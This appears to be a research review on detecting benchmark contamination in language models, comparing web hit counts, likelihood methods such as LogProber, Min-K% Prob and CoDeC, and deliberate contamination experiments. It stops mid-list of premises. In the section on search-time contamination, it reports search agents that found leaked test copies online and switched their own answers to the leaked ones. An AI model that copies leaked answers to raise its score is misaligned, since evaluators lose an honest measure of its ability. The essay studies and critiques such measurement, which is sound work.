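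Reddy and Karmakar note that both tests rank the four subject categories in the same order, with science and technology first and the humanities last. Two random orders would match one time in 24, so this is some evidence of a connection, but scientific questions may have more predictable words and options. A stronger check would test whether the behavioural tasks flagged the 71 questions that the web search flagged more often than they flagged the others. This would need no new data, since both tests used the same questions.

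### Models that search the web while answering

Many current models can search the web during a test, so a page can affect their scores even if it was never in the training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked whether three search agents from the company Perplexity had retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

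This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The rates were about 1% for SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% for GPQA (graduate-level science). In some logs, the agent had worked out its own answer, found a different one in the leaked dataset, and switched to that one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents scored at least 10 and 20 percentage points higher on the questions with a leaked copy than on the others. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which difficulty can't explain because the questions were the same. The effect on the total score is small, about half a point for Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% × 15) if the 15% means percentage points.

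Hugging Face is unlikely to be the only source of test copies. The check flagged only pages with both the site's name and the test's name in their address, so it missed copies anywhere else. In another experiment, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before each test was released. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, though the agents may also have lost some legitimate sources among the newer pages. Scores on GPQA hardly changed, even with search turned off. The findings may not apply to every search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face link at the time.

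A model with search can find answers posted after its training cutoff, even the day before the test. The number of copies also matters less, because one page with the answer at the top of the results is enough, and another thousand further down add almost nothing. A question with three hits could be fully exposed while one with a million hits is not, so a correlation with hit counts is weak evidence of whether the model copied its answers. Researchers may not need hit counts as a proxy if the developer provides the search logs, which show the pages the model opened.

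## What do generation likelihoods add?

A hit count measures the web, which is only loosely connected to a model's training data. A generation likelihood comes from the model itself, so it avoids the search engine's errors and already reflects how the developer filtered the training data. If training made a model more familiar with a text, the likelihood should be higher, even if the text came from a private archive and gets no hits.

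The main weakness of likelihoods is that they are also high for some texts that weren't in the model's training data. The test also requires the probability of every token in a text that the researcher chooses, which developers of closed models usually don't provide. Researchers therefore mostly test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

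A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + ...

Probabilities are at most 1, so the sum of their logarithms is never positive, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable text. This invented example treats each word as one token and uses natural logarithms.

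| Phrase | Token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Average per token | Average per character | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | 0.001, 0.4, 0.5 | -8.52 | -2.84 | -0.57 | 17 |
| kick the blanket | 0.001, 0.4, 0.002 | -14.04 | -4.68 | -0.88 | 108 |

Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 17 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens.

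Almost every extra token lowers a text's total log-likelihood, so ranking by the total would put short texts above long ones. Averaging removes this effect. Researchers who compare several models often average over characters rather than tokens, because models divide text into tokens differently. Some papers report a question's entropy, which here means roughly the average log-probability with the sign reversed. A memorised question should have a high average log-probability and therefore a low entropy.

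### Memorised or just predictable?

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model to raise the log-likelihood of its training texts, so a text that appeared many times should end up with a high likelihood. But the same adjustments also raise the likelihood of texts that resemble the training data. A short question in everyday words, or one that follows a standard exam formula, can therefore have a high likelihood even if it wasn't in the training data.

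It also matters which text the researcher measures. For a question with its answer, the log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(question and answer) = log p(question) + log p(answer | question)

The first part depends on the wording of the question and does not indicate whether the model has seen the answer. The second part is high if the model memorised the answer, but also if it can work the answer out. For example, many models will very confidently continue the sequence 17817817817817817 with an 8, although this exact puzzle was almost certainly not in their training data (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024, *LogProber*). The likelihood of a phrase inside a prompt, which Gluck and colleagues used for idioms, also depends on the surrounding sentence and any worked examples.

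Yax and colleagues designed LogProber to use only the question. It adds up the question's token log-probabilities from left to right. If the model has memorised the question, the first few words should be enough to identify it. Every later token then has a probability close to 1, and the running total flattens. LogProber summarises the shape of the running total's curve as one number, and a value below 1 suggests contamination.

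They tried it with Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Cognitive Reflection Test, seven short puzzles that psychologists have used for years. The famous originals averaged -0.40, while seven rewritten versions published after the model's training averaged 2.64. They then trained copies of the model on the rewritten puzzles in different ways, with each puzzle appearing 30 times.

| What the model learned to predict | Does LogProber flag the puzzles? | Effect on accuracy |
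|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Large increase |
| Question only | Yes | No increase |
| Answer only, given the question | No | Large increase |

In the last row, contamination raised the score without making the question more probable, so a correlation between question likelihood and accuracy would not detect it. Developers often train a model on answers alone in the later stages of training, when they teach it to follow instructions.

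Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict human behaviour in 160 psychology experiments, counting only its errors on the participants' responses. A LogProber check on Centaur could reveal whether the original Llama had memorised the descriptions of the experiments, but it would probably miss anything the model learned about the responses from the extra training.

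### Three tests that don't compare items

#### MMLU subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU and checked it for contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if GPT-3 had memorised the questions, it should predict their text unusually well and also answer them correctly. For each subject, they compared the average log-probability of the questions, without answers, with GPT-3's accuracy. The correlation was -0.43 with no solved examples in the prompt and -0.56 with a few.

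Their explanation of this result gets the sign of the correlation wrong. They correctly say that memorised questions should have low entropy and high accuracy, which would be a negative correlation, but then treat the absence of a positive correlation between entropy and accuracy as evidence against memorisation. The conclusion makes sense only for log-probability, which is what their graph shows. Memorisation should produce a positive correlation between log-probability and accuracy, and both coefficients are negative.

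With 57 subjects, the 95% intervals run from about -0.62 to -0.19 and from -0.72 to -0.35. GPT-3 therefore did worse in subjects whose questions it predicted more easily, just as models did worse on idioms with more hits. One possible reason is question length. Later words in a long question are easier to predict because more context comes before them, and the Professional Law questions, which contain long case descriptions, were among those GPT-3 answered least accurately. Formulaic wording could have a similar effect.

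Hendrycks and colleagues add that most of the questions came from documents or websites with the answers on a separate page. So GPT-3 could have memorised some questions without their answers, which would not have raised its accuracy.

#### Questions about population statistics

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) applied the MMLU test to their own benchmark, which asks models for US statistics, such as the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. They plotted question entropy against score for 169 tasks and two models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4. They report no positive correlation and conclude that there is no evidence of memorised question-answer pairs.

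This repeats the MMLU paper's error, because memorisation would produce a negative correlation between entropy and score. We would expect no positive correlation with or without memorisation. Elsewhere, Plečko and colleagues say they found no relationship at all, which would be more relevant, but they don't give a coefficient.

Question likelihood is also a poor proxy for contamination on this benchmark. The researchers wrote the questions from templates, while the answers come from public surveys and government records. A model could have memorised an FBI table of arrests without seeing a question about it. Models did best on four of the ten datasets, and for three of those the detailed figures are on official websites.

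#### Models that took GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models instead of questions. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that closely match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably adapted to GSM8K in particular. The largest drops were about 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

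They also found that models with bigger score drops tended to give GSM8K a higher log-likelihood per character, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. The abstract reports a Spearman's r squared of 0.36, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. The main text's version is more plausible, because they also report a Kendall's tau of 0.29, and an r squared of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6, which normally comes with a tau of about 0.42. If the main text is right, the likelihood ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranking of score drops, not 36%.

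The exceptions show that likelihood can mislead in both directions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its later training leaked the correct reasoning steps without the questions. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and almost no drop, and their open training data contains only a handful of GSM8K problems. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the highest and lowest likelihoods of any model, but their drops were similar.

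Some models are also better than others at predicting any arithmetic problem. A better measure of familiarity would therefore be a model's log-likelihood on GSM8K minus its log-likelihood on GSM1k. GSM1k's problems are new but very similar to GSM8K's, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of this general ability.

#### Why the unit of comparison matters

| Study | One data point | Likelihood of | Compared with | Correlation |
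|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A subject | Its questions | Accuracy | -0.43 and -0.56 |
| Plečko and colleagues | A task | Its questions | Score | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model | The GSM8K test | Score drop on new problems | 0.36 |
| Gluck and colleagues | An idiom | The idiom in a sentence | Similarity score | -0.03 |

Only the idiom study tests whether a model does better on the individual items to which it assigns higher probability. Averages for whole subjects can show the opposite relationship. In this invented example, half the questions in each of two subjects have leaked.

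| Questions | Average log-probability per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Law, leaked | -1.5 | 50% |
| Law, not leaked | -2.0 | 30% |
| Law, all | -1.75 | 40% |
| Marketing, leaked | -2.5 | 80% |
| Marketing, not leaked | -3.0 | 60% |
| Marketing, all | -2.75 | 70% |

Within each subject, the leaked questions are more probable and the model's accuracy on them is 20 percentage points higher. But law questions are more predictable and harder than marketing questions, so the subject averages show a negative relationship between likelihood and accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues could have found their negative correlations even if leaked answers had raised GPT-3's score in every subject. Correlating likelihood and accuracy within each subject would avoid this problem.

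Comparing models can suggest that leakage inflated some models' scores, but it can't identify the leaked questions. Models from the same family also share much of their training data, so they are not fully independent data points.

### Removing plain predictability

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a simple correction called Min-K% Prob. It ignores the tokens that the model predicts easily and averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k%:

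Min-K% Prob = (1 / E) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) over the k% least likely tokens

E is the number of tokens in that group, and k = 20 worked best in their trials. The method assumes that an unseen text nearly always contains a few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. One GSM8K problem begins with James writing a 3-page letter to 2 friends. Any model can predict much of the ordinary wording, but only one that has memorised the problem is likely to predict the name and the numbers.

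To test Min-K% Prob, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. It has 394 older pages that the models had probably trained on and 394 pages created in 2023 or later, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

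Even 0.72 may overstate how well the method works, because the method may partly be telling old topics from new ones. A page about a 2023 event contains new names and dates, and an older model would assign these a low probability whether or not it had seen similar pages. *Gap-K%* (2026), a later refinement of the same approach, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two test sets.

The correction also doesn't fully remove the effect of predictability. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob tends to misclassify unseen texts made up of common words as training data. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob's average detection score across five models was 62.3 for the shortest texts, almost the same as the 62.2 for plain perplexity. Paraphrasing the texts lowered both scores to about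 58. Short texts matter here because many test questions, and nearly all idioms, are short. Shi and colleagues found that detection was harder for shorter texts and smaller models.

#### Testing a whole dataset with CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, take a different approach with a method called CoDeC. They measure how the likelihood of an item changes when they put another item from the same dataset in front of it:

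change = average log-probability with the extra item - average log-probability without it

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model by revealing the format and style. If the model already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what it memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose log-probability falls when the example is added, so if it falls for 170 items out of 200, the score is 85%. Each item is compared with itself, so its general predictability largely cancels out.

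CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the plain likelihood. The comparison has a weakness similar to WikiMIA's, because the seen datasets were parts of training corpora and the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. Zawalski and colleagues avoided this weakness in a further experiment, where they trained four models on particular datasets and the CoDeC score for each dataset rose above 90%.

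The method gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't replace hit counts in an item-by-item correlation. But it should give a high score if the model trained on the entire test file, which such a correlation wouldn't detect.

A high score doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. A model trained on part of MMLU also got a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on closely related or synthetic questions can also produce a high score. Unseen datasets mostly score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and treating scores above 80% as a warning.

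### Can these methods pick out individual items?

Yax and colleagues tested LogProber on a Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on some questions from MMLU and from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. LogProber distinguished these questions from others with over 98% accuracy. But they had trained the model on the questions shortly before the test, as part of a fairly small set of examples, whereas in pretraining a question may appear once among trillions of tokens.

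In a diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested several methods under more realistic conditions. The thesis introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems. Half come from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages that four open models had all trained on. Mathis wrote or translated the other problems, or took them from recent competitions and forum posts. The two halves have the same mix of problem types, from simple word problems to hard competition questions.

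Mathis used 70 problems to adjust each method and the other 30 to test it on all four models, for 120 predictions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | 56% |
| Exact reproduction of short word sequences | 53% |
| ContaTraces, which uses the shape of the cumulative log-likelihood | 50% |
| Average log-likelihood of short word sequences | 49% |
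| Similarity of repeated answers | 48% |

None of the methods did significantly better than guessing, and combining them didn't help when Mathis tested the models separately. With only 30 test problems, the study could have missed a modest ability to detect contamination, and the interval for Min-K% Prob runs from 48% to 64%. The study does rule out results close to LogProber's 98% for the methods it tested, at least on problems from these models' ordinary pretraining data.

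#### What this does to a correlation

Suppose half the items in a test have leaked, and the model gets 70% of the leaked items and 50% of the others right. Leakage is worth 20 percentage points per leaked item, and it raises the overall score from 50% to 60%. A researcher who can't see the training data flags half the items with a method that is right 56% of the time. Of the flagged items, 56% have leaked, and of the rest, 44%. The expected scores are:

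flagged: 0.56 × 70 + 0.44 × 50 = 61.2%

not flagged: 0.44 × 70 + 0.56 × 50 = 58.8%

The 20-point effect has shrunk to 2.4 points. The researcher would need about 6,400 items to get the margin of error down to that size, and most benchmarks are smaller. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to being right about 66% of the time, which would give a difference of 6.4 points. Getting the margin of error down to 6.4 points would take about 900 items, and Gluck and colleagues probably had 200 idioms.

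This calculation assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to question difficulty. If harder questions are more predictable to the model, as the MMLU results suggest they may be, the remaining difference could disappear or become negative.

### Likelihood can track accuracy without a leak

A positive correlation would also be hard to interpret. In *When are likely answers right?* (June 2026), Zenn and Geiping compared the probability of a model's own response with whether the response was correct, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks.

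Across the questions in a benchmark, accuracy usually rose with the probability of the response. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition problems. For one Qwen3 model, it was nearly perfect there when responses were sorted into ten groups by probability and averaged within each group, but this averaging makes the relationship look much tighter than it is for individual responses. For the same model, the relationship was weaker but still positive on MMLU and three other benchmarks, and negative on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions.

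Zenn and Geiping also compared 32 generated responses to the same question. The more probable responses were usually no more likely to be right than the less probable ones. For individual questions, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500.

Difficulty would explain both results. A model tends to be more confident and more often correct on easy questions than on hard ones. This produces a correlation between likelihood and accuracy across questions, but not among responses to the same question, whose difficulty doesn't change. Leaked answers could produce the same pattern across questions, because a model would also give a memorised answer confidently and correctly, but the study did not test for leakage. Anyone who uses an answer's likelihood as a proxy for exposure would therefore need to control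 for difficulty, for example with success rates from people who took the same test.

### Do two null results count twice?

Finding no correlation with likelihoods adds less to the same finding with hit counts if both tests would fail for the same reasons. A researcher with both results may still feel much safer than with either one alone.

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that contamination raised the score. Each test gives a null result 95% of the time if contamination had no effect, and still does so 60% of the time if it did, because the proxies are poor. After one null result, the probability that contamination raised the score falls to 39%. If the two tests fail independently, a second null result lowers it to 29%. If they always fail together, the second result leaves it at 39%.

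Generation likelihoods are worth testing as well as hit counts because some of the causes of error differ, especially if the researcher doubts that the search counts reflect the training data. Search engines miscount pages and developers remove duplicates, which can make a hit count misleading without affecting the likelihood. A likelihood can be misleadingly high because an idiom is easy to guess from its sentence, which has no effect on the number of hits.

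But the tests share other weaknesses. Both use the same items and scores, so scores near the maximum or an unreliable automatic measure weaken both correlations. Both proxies tend to be higher for common phrases, so if common phrases are harder to explain, both tests could miss a benefit from exposure. Searching for the question and measuring its likelihood both miss answers that leaked in different wording. Neither test works if the model saw every item equally often. For benchmarks taken from the web, these shared weaknesses probably matter more than the separate ones, so two null results should count as only slightly stronger evidence than one.

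A researcher with both proxies can roughly gauge their overlap by correlating them across the items. If they rank the items in nearly the same order, the second null result adds little to the first. If the two rankings are almost unrelated, at least one proxy must be a poor measure of exposure.

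## Does seeing a text more often raise the score?

Even if hit counts ranked texts by how often they appear in the training data, the test would still work only if models do better on items that appear there more often. The best evidence comes from models whose training data researchers assembled themselves or can search.

### Putting copies of a test into the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated models in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Each model then wrote solutions to the problems, and a program checked the final answers.

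With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. One copy of MATH is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. 100 copies therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need over 140,000 copies to reach 2%. It would probably memorise the test from far fewer, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Nobody can work out the threshold from models this small.

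A single copy did affect the likelihoods. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the lowest average loss models could reach on MATH with unlimited computing power and no contamination was 3.594, a perplexity of about 36. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss. The estimate extrapolates a long way from five small models, but one copy clearly made the text much easier for the models to predict without helping them produce correct answers.

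Scores also differed between problems that a model had seen equally often. The solutions run from 15 to 1,949 tokens, and models did worse on problems with longer ones. The gap grew at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. For the largest model trained on 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Later training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, and so did fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems if the model had seen more than ten copies of the test.

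Within each of these models, every problem had the same number of copies, so comparing copy counts with scores across problems would not have shown whether extra copies raise scores. The same is true of a leaked test file, because its problems are copied together.

An earlier experiment by Bordt and colleagues (2025) is closer to the hit-count test. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, they repeated different parts of their benchmarks different numbers of times within one training run, using models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Scores rose predictably with repetition and model size, although enough fresh data could cancel the gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) includes a replication of this experiment and nine other experiments in a single pretraining run. Together, the ten experiments change only 1.8% of the training data, so researchers can use one run to study many questions.

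### Counting a term together with its meaning

For larger models, researchers mostly have to search an existing corpus and compare the counts with scores. These counts can be wrong even when the corpus is open. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* reports that OLMo 2's final training stage used data that the public index doesn't cover, so a search misses any copies in that data. *Dreaming Up Authors* calls its counts of paper titles, which depended heavily on capitalisation, an unreliable measure of prevalence.

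Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, took more care over what they counted. They tested whether models could explain shorthand from hospital notes, a task much like explaining idioms. Their main test used 147 pairs of an acronym and a meaning. To estimate how often a corpus connects the two, they:

1. counted the documents that contain both the acronym and the meaning
2. took a sample of up to 500 and had GPT-4o judge whether the acronym has that meaning in each one
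3. multiplied the total by the share that passed.

The second step is needed because "CA" can mean cancer or California, and a page about a cancer clinic in Los Angeles may contain both "CA" and "cancer". If 10,000 documents contain both terms and 100 of the 500 sampled use "CA" to mean cancer, the estimate is 2,000.

Across the models, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with accuracy, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts without the check. The ranges overlap, but Jia and colleagues report that the check improved every correlation. This makes sense because a page that uses the letters in another sense raises a term's rank without teaching the model what the term means. Counting idioms without their explanations has the same weakness.

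Experiments also provide evidence that the answers matter. In another experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues review, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained models on test questions with or without their answers, and saw significant gains when the answers were included. In the LogProber experiments, training on questions alone raised the questions' likelihood but not the model's accuracy.

A term that people use often may rarely be explained in the text a model has seen. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes. Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in the open corpus Dolma use it in that sense, and none in C4. Every model they tried except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Across 100 such terms, the correlation between frequency in the notes and in Dolma was only 0.15.

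Jia and colleagues also looked at 12 disputed medical claims, where the content of the documents mattered more than their number. The claims that fluoridated water causes cancer and that magnets treat arthritis had the highest shares of supporting documents, and none of the three models with open training data denied either one. Dolma had only about 330 documents in favour of magnets, compared with 46,000 linking vaccines to autism. Twelve claims are too few for a firm conclusion, but a raw count would have wrongly ranked the vaccine claim above the magnet claim.

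None of this proves that frequency caused the higher accuracy. Common medical terms may also be easier to guess from context, and some of the test passages spell out the acronym. Larger models also seem to need fewer exposures. Four LLaMA models trained on the same corpus scored from 44% (7 billion parameters) to 64% (65 billion), and the larger ones did reasonably well even on terms with relatively few examples.

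### Does familiar material make a test easier?

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) measured how closely benchmarks resembled the Pile and C4 in wording and meaning, then checked whether models trained on those corpora did better on more similar material. Across the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tests, no measure of similarity correlated significantly with performance. Within each task, the items a model got right were not consistently closer to any training document than the ones it got wrong.

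The comparison of whole tasks was a weak test. Yauney and colleagues calculated 30 correlations, so they required a p-value below 0.0017 to avoid false alarms. Their p-values imply that they had only about 16 tasks, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.7 to pass. Two came close, at -0.67 and -0.64. Both were between Flan-T5's performance and a measure of how much the word pairs in a task differ from those in the corpus, and a negative correlation is what one would expect if similarity helps.

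Comparing individual items is more persuasive, but an item's similarity to the training data doesn't show that the model was exposed to the answer. Yauney and colleagues illustrate this with posts from online forums. Models can often identify which forum a post came from, but they do no better than chance at predicting whether it was written before or after noon. Both tasks use the same texts, so their similarity to the training data is nearly identical.

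Similarity did matter when the researchers held the task constant. They translated the forum posts from English into other languages, a little at a time, and the model's scores generally fell as the text became less like its mostly English training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* held the test constant and changed the training corpus. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model scored 73.7% after training on FineWeb-Edu, 70.2% after DCLM and 60.8% after C4. Ranking the corpora by how well their word frequencies match the test's gives the same order. But the comparison covers only three corpora, and FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered for educational content, presumably explains more science as well as using more of its vocabulary.

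These results suggest that differences in difficulty can easily hide the effect of training data when researchers compare unrelated tasks or items. They don't show that the training data has no effect. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved that similarity helps, and that a benefit from similarity could not show up in a model that fails everything or solves everything.

### Is one occurrence enough?

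Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training corpora of seven models for overlaps with 13 benchmarks. Their method, ConTAM, rates a rule for flagging contaminated items by how much the flagged items seem to raise a model's score. To estimate this, they compared the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the unflagged items, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3.

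The flagged items seemed to raise the scores of the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The gains were roughly 2 to 8 points for the Pythia models, which are smaller and weaker.

Singh and colleagues then tried ignoring any overlap that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus, because they expected rare overlaps to be harder for a model to exploit. But the stricter rules mostly discarded items that had contributed to the gain, and otherwise made no difference.

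This seems to contradict the MATH experiments, where ten copies had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the largest LLaMA model is about 190 times bigger than the largest model in those experiments. Another is that many of the 13 benchmarks need only a short answer, while a model has to recall an entire solution to benefit from a copy of MATH. A string with only one exact match may also have many slightly altered copies, so a model could have seen an item with a count of 1 many more times.

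The result shows that items with few occurrences can benefit, but items with 100 might benefit more, so repetition may still matter. The reported gains may also be too high, because Singh and colleagues chose the cutoff for each model and benchmark that gave the statistically clearest gain, which tends to pick out favourable chance results. They acknowledge that searching through unsuitable rules could favour ones that flag easy items.

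Some overlaps brought no gain. Under the most lenient settings, ConTAM could flag up to about 90% of some benchmarks for the Pythia models without finding any advantage. Either the matches were meaningless or the models were too weak to benefit from them, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How reworded items can raise every score

Contamination can also raise scores on items the model wasn't trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates (reworded items with the same logic). They then tested the model on the original items from both halves. MuSR, in this table, contains questions about short mystery stories.

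| Benchmark | Trained on | Score before | Score, trained half | Score, other half | Average rise | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| MuSR | Regenerated stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 20.0 | -0.4 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 8.0 | 1.5 |
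| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 0.8 | 3.0 |

On MuSR, training on the regenerated stories raised the score by about 20 points in both halves, so even a researcher who knew exactly which items had duplicates in the training data would have found no advantage for them. Adding the same 20 points to every item's score keeps the items in the same order and doesn't change a rank correlation. But on MBPP, exact copies mainly helped the items that the model had trained on, so comparing the two halves would have revealed the contamination.

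Exact-phrase counts would also miss exposure to a regenerated story and the effect of that exposure on the other items. A regenerated story shares few long strings with the original, so its presence in the corpus wouldn't increase the original's count.

The gains also appeared at a more realistic rate of duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that Olmo 3's data held roughly four semantic duplicates of each MBPP item in every 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned three models on data containing duplicates of half the MuSR items, at that rate for each item. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

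How far this applies to other benchmarks is uncertain. Training on paraphrases barely raised the score on ZebraLogic, though about half of that test was already in Olmo 3's training data. In the experiments with half of each benchmark, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning in the training examples, so Olmo 3 may have learned better methods as well as what the test was like. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real progress in programming than contamination. But training on texts that were merely similar to the test items didn't produce comparable gains on any of the three benchmarks.

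The small models in the MATH experiments gained nothing on reworded problems, and they could hardly solve any mathematics problem without copying a solution. Olmo 3 could already answer two thirds of the MuSR questions, so it had skills that the extra training could improve.

### Common answers are easier even without a leak

A positive correlation can also appear when no test item has leaked. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. In one, the model had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a set number of places through the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it got 97% right for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

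GPT-4 didn't need to have seen any of these answers before. A language model learns to predict likely text, and when it can't apply a rule reliably, it tends to produce likely text instead. GPT-4 once decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare version.

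*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a related effect in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a model with open training data. Early in training, on most of nine comparison tasks, such as identifying which of two countries has the larger area, the model relied mainly on how common the names were. People tend to write more about large countries, so this shortcut can produce correct answers without any knowledge of areas.

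Human results can help show how much of a correlation comes from ordinary difficulty. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. "Advocaat", for example, is a football coach's surname, an egg-based drink and a lawyer. They counted how often each answer appeared in a million sentences of Dutch news. Both models and people did better on puzzles with more common answers, with rank correlations of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people.

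The people hadn't trained on a leaked copy of the puzzles, so most of the models' correlation probably arises because common words are easier to think of. The gap between the models' 0.45 and the people's 0.34 is weak evidence of anything more. Each puzzle's human score comes from three answers, while its model score comes from 162 (27 model settings times six clue orders). The human scores are therefore much noisier, which would weaken their correlation even if word frequency mattered equally to both groups. The clues come from Dutch Wikipedia, though, so text the models had seen may have helped them somewhat.

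### Where more copies stop helping

The evidence fits a curve in which the score stays flat at first as the number of copies grows, then rises, then levels off once the model can reliably produce the answer. For very small models recalling long solutions, the rise comes somewhere between 10 and 100 copies. For larger models and shorter answers, it seems to begin much earlier, perhaps with the first copy. If the copies contain neither the answer nor anything that helps the model find it, the score may never rise.

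Whether a correlation appears therefore depends on which part of the curve the test items cover. Suppose a model correctly explains 20% of the terms it has seen explained 10 times, 60% of those it has seen explained 100 times, 90% at 1,000 times and 92% at 100,000. A test of obscure terms with 10 to 1,000 explanations each would show a strong correlation. A test of 200 familiar idioms with 1,000 to 100,000 explanations each would show a difference of at most two points between the rarer and more common halves, with a margin of error of about eight points. The model's high score on the idioms would come almost entirely from exposure, but the correlation would be close to zero.

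## What does a null correlation establish?

Anyone who concludes from a null correlation that contamination does not explain a score is relying on four premises:

1. The proxy ranks the items roughly by how often the model met them, with their answers, in training.
2. The model met some items much more often than others.
3. If exposure raised the score, the model did better on the items it had met more often, and nothing else about those items cancelled the benefit.
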